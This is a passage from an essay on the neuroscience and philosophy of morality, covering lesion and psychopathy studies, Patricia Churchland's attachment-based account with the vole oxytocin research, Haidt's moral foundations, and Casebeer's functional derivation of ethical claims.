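Other experiments suggest that these patients have more than one problem. A 2018 review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that they tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions. If a woman puts what she thinks is poison in a friend's coffee and it turns out to be sugar, most people blame her severely, but a patient may see little wrong because nobody got hurt. A lack of horror at violence doesn't obviously explain why a patient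 would fail to give weight to what the woman believed.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Someone who calculated without emotion would accept a small offer, because a little money is better than none. But patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation in terms of altered emotional responsiveness won't work. Koenigs and colleagues had already suggested in their 2007 paper that the damage both weakens concern for others and makes it harder for patients to control their anger when provoked. If so, "less emotion" is too crude a description of what the patients have lost.

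Damage to a brain region can show that people need it for normal moral judgment, which scans of healthy people cannot. But a region can be necessary for moral judgment without being devoted to it. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for forming memories and imagining scenes. These patients approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people did, the opposite of the result for ventromedial damage, and their skin responses showed stronger emotional arousal. So normal answers to these dilemmas also depend on the hippocampus, even though it is not specialized for moral judgment.

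### Whether sacrificing one to save five shows concern for the five

Guy Kahane has argued that approving of a sacrifice in a dilemma doesn't make someone's judgment utilitarian in any interesting sense. A utilitarian cares equally about everyone's welfare, and accepts harming one person only for that reason. A contract killer might give the same answer as a utilitarian on Koenigs's test, and say that he would push the man, because he doesn't mind killing.

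Kahane and Nicholas Shackel showed the dilemmas from that test to five professional philosophers, who found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones. In 2015 Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues asked people about other matters on which utilitarians have distinctive views, such as how much to help strangers in distant countries. People who approved of sacrificing one to save several were no more generous or impartial in general, and they tended to score higher on psychopathic traits.

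A 2013 imaging study, *Cold or calculating?*, tested whether people who approve of these sacrifices reason more or feel less. It linked approval to reduced activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, which the researchers interpreted as a weaker aversion to causing harm. That interpretation is itself a reverse inference, but it is consistent with evidence from patients. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several groups with blunted emotion who approve of such sacrifices more often, including people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

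Greene can reply that he uses "utilitarian" to describe the content of an answer, not the motive behind it. That usage is reasonable, but it means the answer alone isn't evidence of careful reasoning about the greater good. Quinlan and Cohen make this point more generally. If half the participants choose to divert a trolley, we can't infer that half of them reasoned as utilitarians, because some may have guessed, made a mistake, or asked what a brave person would do.

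People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas also don't reliably predict what they do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues told people that five mice in a cage would get a painful but non-lethal shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in another cage. Of the people who only read about the situation, 34% said they would let the five get the shock, but only 16% of those who faced the cages did so. The second group's earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict who would press the button.

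### Psychopathy and the need for emotion

Studying people with psychopathy is another way to test whether moral understanding depends on emotion. James Blair proposed that another person's distress normally makes a child pull back, much as some animals stop attacking when their opponent signals submission. A child who pulls hair sees the other child cry, feels bad, and comes to feel bad at the thought of pulling hair. Talking in class makes no one cry, so it seems wrong only while there is a rule against it. If psychopaths lack this reaction to distress, they should have trouble telling moral rules from conventional ones.

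Blair's 1995 study seemed to confirm this, but it compared only ten psychopaths with ten other inmates. The psychopaths seldom mentioned the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. In 2012, Aharoni's team tested 109 inmates and found no overall link between psychopathy and poor sorting, though the study wasn't an exact repeat of Blair's, for the reason Levy gave. Still, Blair's finding, which was the main evidence that psychopaths can't draw the distinction at all, now looks much less secure. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found only small links between psychopathy and moral judgment in general.

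EVR still knew the norms after he lost much of his normal emotional response to brain damage, so people apparently don't need that response to retain moral knowledge. Anderson's two patients with brain damage are some evidence that people need it to acquire that knowledge. Psychopathy also begins early in life, so if emotion were essential for learning which acts count as moral wrongs, Aharoni's participants should have done badly. They did fairly well, although those with the greatest emotional deficits did somewhat worse.

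So emotion does not seem to be necessary for knowing which acts other people consider morally wrong. The evidence fits better with the weaker claim that emotion helps people treat harm to others as a reason in its own right, both when they learn about it and when they act. Someone who defines moral understanding as treating harm in this way will conclude that psychopaths lack it, but that conclusion depends on the definition, and no sorting task could test it.

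### Brain lesions and crime

Some people turn to crime after a brain injury. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, found 17 such cases in the medical literature. In 15 of them the person had no criminal record before the injury, and in the other two the crimes stopped after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes. The injuries were in various places, and at least seven were wholly outside the ventromedial and orbital prefrontal cortex, where cases like EVR's would lead doctors to expect them.

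The researchers then asked whether the damaged places had something else in common. Using scans of healthy people at rest, they mapped the areas functionally connected to each damaged site, meaning those whose activity rises and falls together with activity at that site. They then looked for areas that appeared on all or most of the maps. All 17 sites were connected to the inferior orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and to the front of the temporal lobes. Sixteen were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The network overlapped with areas that are active when people judge value or work out what others are thinking, but not with those for empathy or cognitive control. A second group of 23 offenders, whose injuries might not have come before their crimes, gave similar results.

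The lack of overlap with empathy areas counts against the idea that brain injury leads to crime mainly by destroying empathy. It doesn't refute the idea, because the map of "empathy" came from an automated survey of published studies, and researchers use the word for several different things.

In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued that this technique, called lesion network mapping, produces almost the same map for any condition. According to VU Amsterdam, where van den Heuvel works, the method repeatedly samples the same standard map of brain connections, so even randomly generated changes lead to the same general networks. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Michael Fox, who co-wrote the 2018 crime study, and Shan Siddiqi responded that proper use of the method includes testing whether a map is specific to the condition.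 Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix the basic problem, and another neuroscientist, František Váša, thinks the truth is somewhere between the two positions.

Darby and colleagues did run such a test, comparing their cases with 63 injuries that had caused four other conditions, so the criticism doesn't rule out their network. But it makes the network less certain than it seemed in 2018. The finding that the injuries lie in different places doesn't depend on the method, and it shows that no single damaged spot is common to all these cases.

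A different approach traces the bundles of fibres that connect brain areas. *White matter disconnection in acquired criminality* (Kletenik, Filley and colleagues, 2025), which Patricia Churchland co-wrote, examined 17 people who became criminals after brain injuries. *Study finds link between brain injury and criminal behavior* (Kelley, 2025) reports that the researchers compared these cases with 706 people who had other symptoms, and that the fibres most often damaged were in the right uncinate fasciculus. This bundle connects the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion, with the orbitofrontal cortex. A break there could separate decisions from emotion, much as Damasio thought had happened to EVR.

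These studies all start from offenders, so they can't show how likely an injured person is to commit a crime. Most people with damage in the same places never become criminals. According to an expert comment from the Science Media Centre, doctors tend to publish single cases when they find a striking link and not when they find none. Famous cases can also be misleading. Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in 1966, had a tumour near his amygdala, but *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) notes that most experts involved said no one could establish that it caused his actions.

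Even similar damage can have different results. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury*, a February 2026 study of people who became aggressive after brain injuries, describes one group of 47 people whose injuries were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Doctors had reported crimes by 25 of them and none by the other 22. Upbringing, opportunity, alcohol and other people's reactions presumably account for some of this difference, as they do among people without brain injuries.

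### Whether these findings favour network models

William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland warned early on against expecting a moral centre in the brain. Their review, *The neural mechanisms of moral cognition* (2003), covered research on moral emotions, understanding other people and abstract moral reasoning. They concluded that much of this research relied on simplified ideas of morality that made experiments practical. Brain activity was more widespread in experiments that more closely resembled real life. Answering a trolley problem in a scanner takes only some of the abilities a nurse needs when a confused patient refuses treatment and the family is shouting.

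Greene and Jonathan Haidt had reached a similar view in 2002, writing that many areas contribute to moral judgment but "none is devoted specifically to it". Later work has largely supported this. In 2023 Frederic Hopp and colleagues scanned 64 people as they judged descriptions of different kinds of wrongdoing, such as harming someone, cheating or betraying a group. Moral violations in general produced more activity than breaches of convention in areas people use to think about other minds. But each kind of wrong produced its own pattern of activity, spread across the cortex.

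The absence of a moral centre in the brain fits Churchland's view that moral perception uses the same machinery as other perception, but it fits many other views equally well. It doesn't tell us whether people follow rules when they make moral judgments, just as the absence of a brain area devoted to driving doesn't tell us whether drivers follow rules.

Koenigs's results show how little the patient studies favour one kind of model over another. Imagine a single unit that approves of an act when

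$$S = b - r - e$$

is above zero, where $b$ is the weight of the benefit, $r$ the weight of a norm against harm, and $e$ the weight of emotional aversion. These numbers are invented. For smothering a baby to save several people, let $b = 3$, $r = 1.5$ and $e = 2$. The score is −0.5, and the unit refuses. Reduce $e$ to 0.5, to imitate the damage, and the score becomes 1, so it approves. For abandoning a baby to avoid work, let $b = 0.5$ and keep the other numbers. The score is −3 before the damage and −1.5 after it, so the unit refuses both times, as Koenigs's patients did.

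A list of written rules can do the same. The first rule might be to refuse anything that feels horrible, and the second to refuse any harm that doesn't save more people than it hurts. Deleting the first rule makes the system approve of smothering the baby but still refuse to abandon it. Both models reproduce the patients' main pattern of answers, so we can't use that pattern to tell which kind of system a brain is.

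Hopp's patterns are closer to the evidence Churchland needs, because Churchland's theory is about patterns and how close they are to one another. But each measured point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and a brain that stored written rules would presumably also show different patterns when it applied different rules. A better test would check whether the distances between patterns predict which acts people confuse, which new cases they find similar, and how their judgments change as they learn. A network model yields predictions about all of these, though a rule-based model might also explain some of them.

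The patients do bear on DeMoss's claim about networks, which is that activating the right pattern both makes a person recognise a moral goal and inclines them to pursue it. EVR could reason well about social and moral problems, yet his conduct collapsed, which suggests that recognition can occur without motivation in a brain, as it does in a simple network. DeMoss could answer that EVR recognised what mattered only when someone described the problem for him in a quiet testing room, and not at home or at work. Saver and Damasio's tests can't rule that out, because they measured how he reasoned about problems on paper, not what he noticed when his own job and marriage were at stake.

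## Patricia Churchland's account of caring as the root of morality

Cases like EVR's suggest that a theory of moral agency has to explain why people care what happens to themselves and others. Patricia Churchland, who helped her husband Paul develop the idea that concepts are positions in a brain's activation space, starts with this question. In *Braintrust* (2011) and *Conscience* (2019), she traces morality to the attachment between mammals and their young. On her account, brains first evolved to keep their own bodies alive. Evolution extended this care to offspring, and in some species to mates, kin and friends. Animals that enjoy company and suffer when they lose it have a reason to learn their group's customs.

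Patricia Churchland had not planned to write about morality. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, she recalls that she went to a talk on voles in 2007 because she had a couple of hours free before her logic class (Churchland, 2024).

### From self-preservation to caring for others

In her 2010 Gifford Lecture, *Morality and the Mammalian Brain*, Churchland treats self-preservation as the most elemental kind of value. An animal that didn't seek water when thirsty or pull away from fire would soon die. She thinks the circuits behind self-preservation changed in mammals, so that "me" grew into "me and mine".

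Her explanation of this change begins with the first warm-blooded animals, about 200 million years ago. They could forage at night and in the cold, but gram for gram they needed about ten times as many calories as cold-blooded animals. This need favoured brains that could quickly learn where to find food. Learning adds branches and connections to nerve cells, so an animal that will learn a great deal has to start life with an immature brain, which leaves it helpless. A turtle can bury her eggs and leave, but an early mammal that abandoned her young would probably have had no surviving offspring, so selection favoured mothers who stayed.

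Churchland calls this story probable, but the early mammals whose behavior might confirm it are extinct. Crocodiles also guard their nests and carry their hatchlings, so parental care doesn't require warm blood. The story more plausibly explains why care became so prolonged and demanding in mammals.

Churchland thinks that once brains could care for offspring, fairly small genetic changes could extend that care to others. One of her examples comes from the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who reported five cases of a wild male chimpanzee adopting an orphan and raising it to maturity. Genetic tests showed that the male was not the father in any of these cases.

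Churchland's account relies heavily on feelings. Friendly contact feels good because it releases the brain's own opioids, while separation and rejection hurt. If a girl's friends won't let her join their game because she cheated yesterday, she has a strong motive to learn the rule against cheating. In *Conscience*, Churchland describes conscience as a person's judgment about right and wrong, which typically reflects the standards of a group they feel attached to.

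### Two kinds of vole

Churchland attended a talk by Larry Young, who studied two species of vole. Montane voles separate after mating, while prairie voles form lasting pairs, and the father helps guard the nest and look after the pups. Young's laboratory looked for differences in how the two species' brains respond to oxytocin and vasopressin, two small signalling molecules that all mammals have. Oxytocin also helps trigger labour and the release of milk.

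A signalling molecule affects only cells that have a receptor for it. Prairie voles have many more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, and more vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum, than montane voles do. Both areas are involved in reward. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, montane voles have more of their oxytocin receptors in areas that control innate sexual behaviour. These differences suggest that mating makes a particular partner rewarding to a prairie vole but not to a montane vole.

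The two species differ in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show that the receptors cause the bond. Drug experiments gave better evidence, and *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reviews several of them. When researchers infused oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles, the females came to prefer a partner to a stranger. A drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. In males, blocking a vasopressin receptor before mating could prevent both the preference for the partner and aggression towards strangers.

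### Bonding without oxytocin receptors

*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made this evidence less secure. The researchers used gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors. After a week with a mate, these voles spent more time huddling with their partner than with a stranger, just as normal voles do. They also cared for their pups, although the mothers raised fewer pups to weaning and the pups were lighter, possibly because the mothers released less milk.

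One possible explanation is that the drugs in the earlier experiments also affected other receptors, just as oxytocin itself can act on a vasopressin receptor. Another is that voles without oxytocin receptors from conception develop a different way of bonding. A drug that suddenly blocks a receptor in an adult brain may be like a blindfold on a sighted person, who usually gets around less well than someone blind from birth. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they couldn't rule out subtler compensation.

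More recent work suggests that the oxytocin receptor affects how bonds form. In *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025), Black, Komatsu and colleagues studied friendships between prairie voles that were not mates. ScienceBlog's *The Love Hormone Shapes Who We Befriend* reports that voles without the receptor were slower to form these friendships and mixed more readily with strangers.

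In September 2026, Long, Hoglen and colleagues reported in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* that lacking the receptor affected male and female voles differently. They recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens through an optical fibre while voles met, mated and chose between a partner and a stranger. Females without the receptor preferred their partners after six hours together, as normal females did, but they were warier of strange males. Among males tested after five days, all ten normal voles preferred their partners, whereas three of the nine without the receptor strongly preferred a stranger. The groups were too small for the exact proportions to mean much. Long and colleagues conclude that voles can bond without the receptor but that it may speed up bonding.

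Churchland told an interviewer, in Undark's *On Neuroscience and Morality*, that oxytocin is "essential for attachment". That now looks too strong, at least if oxytocin has to work through its own receptor, because voles without the receptor still become attached. Her broader claim, that moral behaviour grew out of attachment, doesn't depend on a single molecule, and she had always included vasopressin and other chemicals. But her account was more specific than older theories about natural sympathy because it identified a mechanism, and the evidence for that mechanism is now weaker.

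The human evidence has also weakened. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo, then had them play a game in which an investor could send any amount of his money to a stranger. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. Of 29 investors who took oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of 29 who took the placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when a random process replaced the stranger, which suggests that it didn't simply make people take more risks.

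In *Braintrust*, Churchland wrote that cooperation and trust are sensitive to oxytocin levels. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on oxytocin and trust with more than 600 people and found no overall effect. The team included one of the original researchers. Only an exploratory analysis of one version of the experiment showed signs of an effect, in people who were not very trusting to begin with. Churchland and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman had already urged caution in a 2012 paper, noting that oxytocin in the brain is hard to measure and that studies using nasal sprays are hard to interpret. The failed replication doesn't show that oxytocin has no role in human attachment, since trusting an anonymous partner with money is very different from caring for a baby.

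### Learning norms and weighing constraints

Caring for others doesn't tell anyone how to divide an inheritance or when to keep a secret. Churchland thinks people learn such things partly through reinforcement, by noticing what follows from what they do. A simple version of this learning is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

where $V$ is how rewarding the learner expects an act to be, $r$ is the reward that actually follows, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the expectation changes. Some cells that release dopamine seem to signal the difference between actual and expected reward. Suppose a child expects nothing from sharing a toy, but each time she shares, her father's delight gives a reward of 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, her expectation rises to 0.2 after the first time, 0.36 after the second and about 0.89 after the tenth.

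If a person's friends mocked her for sharing, learning from reward would teach her to stop. In *Moral decision-making and the brain*, Churchland (2005) accepts this. She writes that the reward system normally fosters respect for whatever institutions exist, and she mentions women who opposed votes for women. She thinks institutions can still change because people reflect on their advantages and disadvantages. But learning from reward doesn't explain why someone would start reflecting on an arrangement that everyone around them rewards.

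In the 2005 chapter she keeps the part of Paul Churchland's account in which children learn prototypes of fairness, cheating and exploitation. But recognising an act as cheating is only part of deciding what to do. People also predict what will happen and evaluate it, which draws on reward, emotion, appetite and mood. She places moral and other practical decisions on a continuum, from choosing a breakfast fruit to deciding how to punish a young murderer. In her memoir she adds that living things have to produce suitable movements as well as recognise patterns. She notes that AI systems have no motivations or offspring, which bears on whether robots could be moral agents.

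Patricia Churchland can therefore say that the confidence trickster recognises his victims' interests but doesn't care about them. She would still have to explain why he doesn't care.

Churchland describes decision-making as constraint satisfaction, which means meeting many demands as well as possible when they can't all be fully met, as in planning the seating at a wedding. In a moral decision, the constraints include desires, habits, reputation and what others expect, and a moral rule is only one of them. Self-control also matters, because a strong immediate desire can outweigh the other constraints.

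Churchland gives no equation for this, but connectionists often score each possible combination with a formula like

$$G = \sum_i b_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}a_i a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if option $i$ is chosen and 0 if not, $b_i$ is the support for that option, and $w_{ij}$ is positive if options $i$ and $j$ fit together and negative if they conflict. A higher score means a better overall fit.

Suppose a manager has one job to fill, and her brother and a better-qualified stranger have both applied. Hiring her brother has a support of 2, from her affection for him. Hiring the stranger has a support of 2.5, from a norm against favouritism and her colleagues' expectations. These two options conflict at −4 because there is only one job. She could also help her brother look for work elsewhere, which has a support of 1 but conflicts with hiring him at −2. Hiring the stranger and helping her brother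 look elsewhere scores 3.5, the highest of any combination, compared with 2.5 for only hiring the stranger and 2 for only hiring her brother.

A network that evaluates one option at a time may never reach that solution. If it starts with nothing chosen and evaluates her brother first, it selects him, because this raises the score from 0 to 2. Adding the stranger would then change the score by 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, and adding help elsewhere would change it by 1 − 2 = −1. Removing her brother would also lower the score, so the network stops at 2. If it evaluates the stranger first, it reaches 3.5. People can get stuck in the same way when the first option that comes to mind shapes how they see the others.

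In this model, two managers who both recognise favouritism can still choose differently because one cares more about her reputation. But the formula puts every consideration on one scale, whereas Churchland says that constraints typically can't be measured against each other. She asks how anyone could weigh the value of training soldiers to kill against the harm to them of becoming killers. She could reply that the numbers represent how strongly each consideration affects the brain, not how much it ought to count.

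She also admits that researchers largely don't know how networks in the brain settle on a solution. Until they can measure the weights before a decision, they can make the model fit almost any choice afterwards. For example, if the manager hires her brother, they can say that affection must have had a support of 5.

### Whether attachment can explain fairness to strangers

The main objection to Churchland's account is that attachment makes people partial, while morality often requires them to be impartial. A judge shouldn't give her son a lighter sentence, and a surgeon shouldn't move a friend up the waiting list for a kidney. Strong attachments also don't seem to be enough to make someone moral, since a gangster may be devoted to his children and loyal to his associates but merciless to everyone else.

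Some of the biological evidence strengthens this objection. Annaliese Beery, who led the 2025 friendship study, says in Neuroscience News' *Friendship Chemistry* that oxytocin affects which voles a vole is social with more than how social it is. *A narrative review on oxytocin* reports that prairie voles depend on oxytocin to groom stressed companions. James Burkett and colleagues, who published the original experiments in 2016, found that voles did this for animals they knew but not for strangers. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that an oxytocin spray made men favour their own group, although after the failed trust replication such results need repeating in larger samples.

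Churchland can reply that attachment is only where morality starts. People also learn norms and solve problems together, and groups that trade with outsiders or settle disputes peacefully have reasons to adopt norms of fair dealing. In the hiring example, the manager is inclined to favour her brother out of affection, but what she has learned outweighs it. Cooperation beyond one's own group does not even require language, since researchers have seen bonobos cooperate with unrelated bonobos from other groups.

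She also denies that morality requires complete impartiality. In *Conscience* she criticises utilitarians who say people should give their own children no special weight, a demand she considers unrealistic for humans. Many people would agree that a father who let his daughter go hungry to feed two strangers' children had done something wrong.

The point about fathers doesn't answer the objection about judges. Almost everyone who thinks parents may favour their children at home also thinks judges may not favour theirs in court, so the objection doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Churchland's reply about learned norms is better, but it leaves attachment explaining less than "root of morality" suggests. Attachment may explain why people care about anyone at all, and why disapproval hurts enough to make them learn norms. But people in societies without norms that protect strangers love their children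 too, so to explain why other societies developed such norms we would have to look at their history, institutions and arguments.

### The dispute over moral modules

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory instead explains fairness by giving it an innate basis of its own. In its original form, the theory proposes five innate foundations, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each evolved in response to a recurring problem, such as protecting children or avoiding disease, and cultures develop them differently. Haidt and his colleagues connected the foundations with modules, specialised mental mechanisms that each respond to a particular kind of situation.

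Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland criticised Haidt's theory in 2011. They argued that he used "innate" and "module" too loosely for anyone to tell what would count against his claims. They also thought his list of five foundations was contrived, because other candidates seemed just as good. Honesty, for instance, isn't on it. Finally, they argued that separate moral modules don't fit what neuroscientists have found about how brains develop and work, since the same circuits take part in many tasks.

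A norm could also be widespread without being innate. People in many parts of the world build boats out of wood because it floats and is easy to shape, which explains the practice without an innate module for boat-building. Norms against cheating may likewise be common because cooperation tends to break down without them. Churchland's account leads us to expect such shared norms, since it holds that people with similar needs are solving similar problems.

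Haidt and his colleague Craig Joseph replied in the same journal. By "innate" they meant organised before experience, like a first draft that experience then revises, so they argued that evidence that moral behaviour changes with learning doesn't refute their theory. They also said the theory didn't require modules that work in isolation from the rest of the mind. They treated the number of foundations as open to revision, and Haidt later proposed a sixth, liberty. They also defended the theory as useful for research. In surveys of Americans, for example, liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more equally.

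This reply narrows the disagreement. Churchland also thinks that infants have social impulses from the beginning and that experience shapes them, so she accepts a first draft of some kind. She and Haidt still disagree about how detailed the draft is. Haidt thinks it already contains something specifically about fairness or purity, whereas Churchland expects that attachment, sensitivity to approval and a general ability to learn will be enough.

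The surveys can't settle this, because adults have had decades to learn their culture's values. Hopp's brain scans, which found a different pattern of activity for each kind of wrong, have the same limitation. Trained readers also show distinctive brain responses to written words, though writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a module for it. Better evidence would come from following infants in societies with very different norms, to see whether they respond to unfair treatment before anyone has rewarded them for doing so.

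## Whether facts about brains and evolution can settle what is right

If a study of infants showed that a sense of fairness is innate, it would help settle the dispute between Haidt and Patricia Churchland, but it wouldn't show that people ought to be fair, since a preference for one's own group might turn out to be innate too. William Casebeer thinks that biology can also tell us what people ought to do. In his doctoral thesis, *Natural Ethical Facts*, Casebeer (2001) argued that moral conclusions follow "deductively from properly construed non-normative premises", that is, premises that state only facts. Paul Churchland supervised the thesis, and a book version appeared in 2003. Two famous arguments seem to rule Casebeer's project out.

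### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then suddenly start saying what people ought to do. "Ought" expresses something new, he wrote, so they owe the reader an explanation of where it came from. Philosophers usually treat this as a point about logic. If $F_1, \dots, F_n$ are statements of fact and $O$ says what someone ought to do, then

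$$F_1, \dots, F_n \not\vdash O$$

which means that $O$ does not follow from the facts alone. For example, it may be a fact that the truth would save Ben money. It doesn't follow that Ann ought to tell him the truth, unless we add that she ought to save him money when she can. A premise like that, which links facts to duties, is a bridge premise.

In 1964, John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from factual premises alone. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." Searle argued that Jones has therefore made a promise, has placed himself under an obligation, is under that obligation, and so ought to pay. Critics replied that Searle had implicitly relied on the norms of promising, and that we can still ask whether people ought to have that practice. Casebeer suggests that evolution may be different, because people can choose whether to make promises but not whether to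 be products of evolution. But people don't choose to age either, and that is no reason to think they ought not to resist aging.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore used his open question argument to deny that "good" can be defined as a natural property, such as being pleasant. If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and nobody who understood the words could doubt the answer. But people can sensibly doubt whether everything pleasant is good. Moore thought the same was true of any other natural property, and concluded that goodness is a simple property that is not part of nature.

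The argument shows at most that "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning. In 1700, someone who knew what "heat" meant could sensibly ask whether heat was the motion of tiny particles, even though it is. Moore later admitted, in a preface he never published, that he had confused the claim that goodness can't be analysed in one particular way with the claim that it can't be analysed at all.

Paul Churchland avoids Hume's problem by claiming less than Casebeer does. He sees no danger that brain scientists will deduce moral conclusions from facts, and he leaves moral theory to moral thinkers.

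Patricia Churchland takes a position between the two. In *Braintrust* she accepts that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is", but points out that people seldom decide what to do by deduction. They weigh many considerations at once, as in her account of constraint satisfaction. A man with a toothache concludes that he ought to see a dentist, and nobody thinks his reasoning is faulty. That is true, but he is reasoning from his desire for the pain to stop as well as from facts about his teeth.

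### Why Casebeer thinks he can cross the gap

Casebeer has to find a bridge premise and show that it isn't just another moral assumption. He relies first on W. V. O. Quine's paper "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), which attacked the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Analytic truths are supposed to be true because of what their words mean, while synthetic truths also depend on how the world is.

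"No unmarried man is married" is true by logic. "No bachelor is married" becomes true by logic if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", but we can do that only if the two expressions mean the same. Quine asked what makes them mean the same. A dictionary only records that people already use them alike. We can't explain it by saying it is analytic, or true by meaning alone, that all and only bachelors are unmarried men, because analyticity is what we were trying to explain. Inventing a language with a list of analytic sentences doesn't help either, since the list doesn't explain what "analytic" means. Quine concluded that there is no sharp line between analytic statements and those that depend on facts, and that experience could lead us to revise any of our beliefs.

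Casebeer argues that Hume and Moore both need a sharp line between definitions and discoveries, which Quine rejected. Moore thought the meaning of "good" ruled out any definition in natural terms, and Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" remains only if nobody can define "ought" in terms of facts. If Quine is right, Casebeer can offer his account of "ought" as a theory and ask us to judge it as we judge other theories.

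This argument allows for Casebeer's theory but gives no evidence for it. It equally allows for the theory that people ought to do whatever makes them richest. Casebeer acknowledges that Quine's own conclusions about ethics were mainly sceptical. The argument also doesn't show that duties follow from facts alone. Even reducing heat to molecular motion required a link between temperature and molecular energy, which physicists accept because it explains so much of what they measure. Casebeer needs a similar link between facts and duties, and a comparable reason to accept it.

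His other source is the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people test their goals much as they test beliefs. Dewey used the term "end-in-view" for a goal that someone holds provisionally while working out what pursuing it would lead to. Casebeer imagines wanting ice cream. He foresees that eating it regularly would make him too large for the cockpit of his stunt plane and might give him a heart attack, so he concludes that the ice cream he desires isn't desirable and eats an apple instead. In time he comes to enjoy apples for their own sake, so what began as a means to health has become an end.

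People revise their goals like this, and facts about arteries matter when they do. But the ice cream failed the test because it conflicted with flying and staying alive, which Casebeer already valued. A torturer could test his plans in the same way and find no conflict among them.

### Proper functions

Casebeer connects facts to duties through the idea of a proper function, which is what a trait is for. A trait's function depends on the history of selection that explains why the trait is there. On Larry Wright's analysis, the function of $X$ is $Z$ if $X$ is there because it does $Z$, and $Z$ is a result of $X$ being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, so it fails by a standard that nobody invented. Functions appeal to Casebeer because they seem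 to be natural facts that already involve success and failure.

How far back we look for a trait's function matters. Over a long enough period, nearly every trait is there because it helped some ancestor to reproduce, and Casebeer doesn't want a theory that makes having children the only purpose in life. Robert Cummins leaves history out and defines a thing's function as what it contributes to some larger system we want to understand, so a hammer that holds a door open has the function of a doorstop. Casebeer thinks this would let almost anything count as a human function.

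He therefore adopts Peter Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory, on which a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. No fixed number of years counts as recent. On this theory, the human appendix has at most a very weak function, whatever it did for our distant ancestors.

Casebeer combines this with Aristotle's idea that to live well is to function well over a whole life. Virtues are states of character that make this possible, and moral claims are claims about what helps or hinders it. He compares functioning well with health, which involves several things that tend to occur together, such as being well fed and free of infection. Doctors don't treat health as a matter of taste just because what is healthy for a person may not be healthy for a plant. Pleasure is a useful but often misleading guide to functioning well, as the ice cream example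 shows. Casebeer thinks trained neural networks best explain how people learn the skills they need for such a life.

### Telling the truth

Truth-telling shows how the theory works. Casebeer draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that conversation depends on people mostly saying what is true and relevant. In steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Selection has recently maintained the human capacity for speech because speech helps people coordinate.
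2. So helping people coordinate is a proper function of that capacity.
3. Speech can do this only if most of what people say is true.
4. People ought to do what allows them to function well.
5. So people ought, in general, to tell the truth.

We can make the third step more precise with some invented numbers. Suppose a listener gains 2 by acting on a true report and loses 3 by acting on a false one. If a proportion $p$ of reports are true, the average result of believing them is

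$$2p - 3(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 0.6. If fewer than 60% of reports are true, listeners do better to ignore them all, and speech stops being useful for coordination.

The result is a general norm of honesty with exceptions. Casebeer says there might be room for lies that support cooperation, and suggests this may be why people tolerate white lies, such as praising a grandmother's pot roast. The white lie about a friend's dull speech would presumably be acceptable for the same reason. Kant, by contrast, ruled out lying by asking whether everyone could act on the liar's principle.

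The calculation also reveals a difficulty. If 95% of what people say is true, a swindler who tells a few profitable lies each year leaves that figure almost unchanged. Communication still works, and the swindler may live very well. Casebeer can reply that people who deceive others tend to lose friends, whom they need to flourish, but that is mostly a reason to avoid getting caught.

The fourth step is the bridge premise, that people ought to do what makes them function well. Someone could accept the first three steps' claims about speech and still question this premise. Casebeer answers that "ought" turns out to be about functioning well, as "heat" turned out to be about molecular motion. That answer is only as good as the theory's results, so it matters whether the theory ever implies that people ought to do something terrible.

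### Whether selection has favoured cruelty

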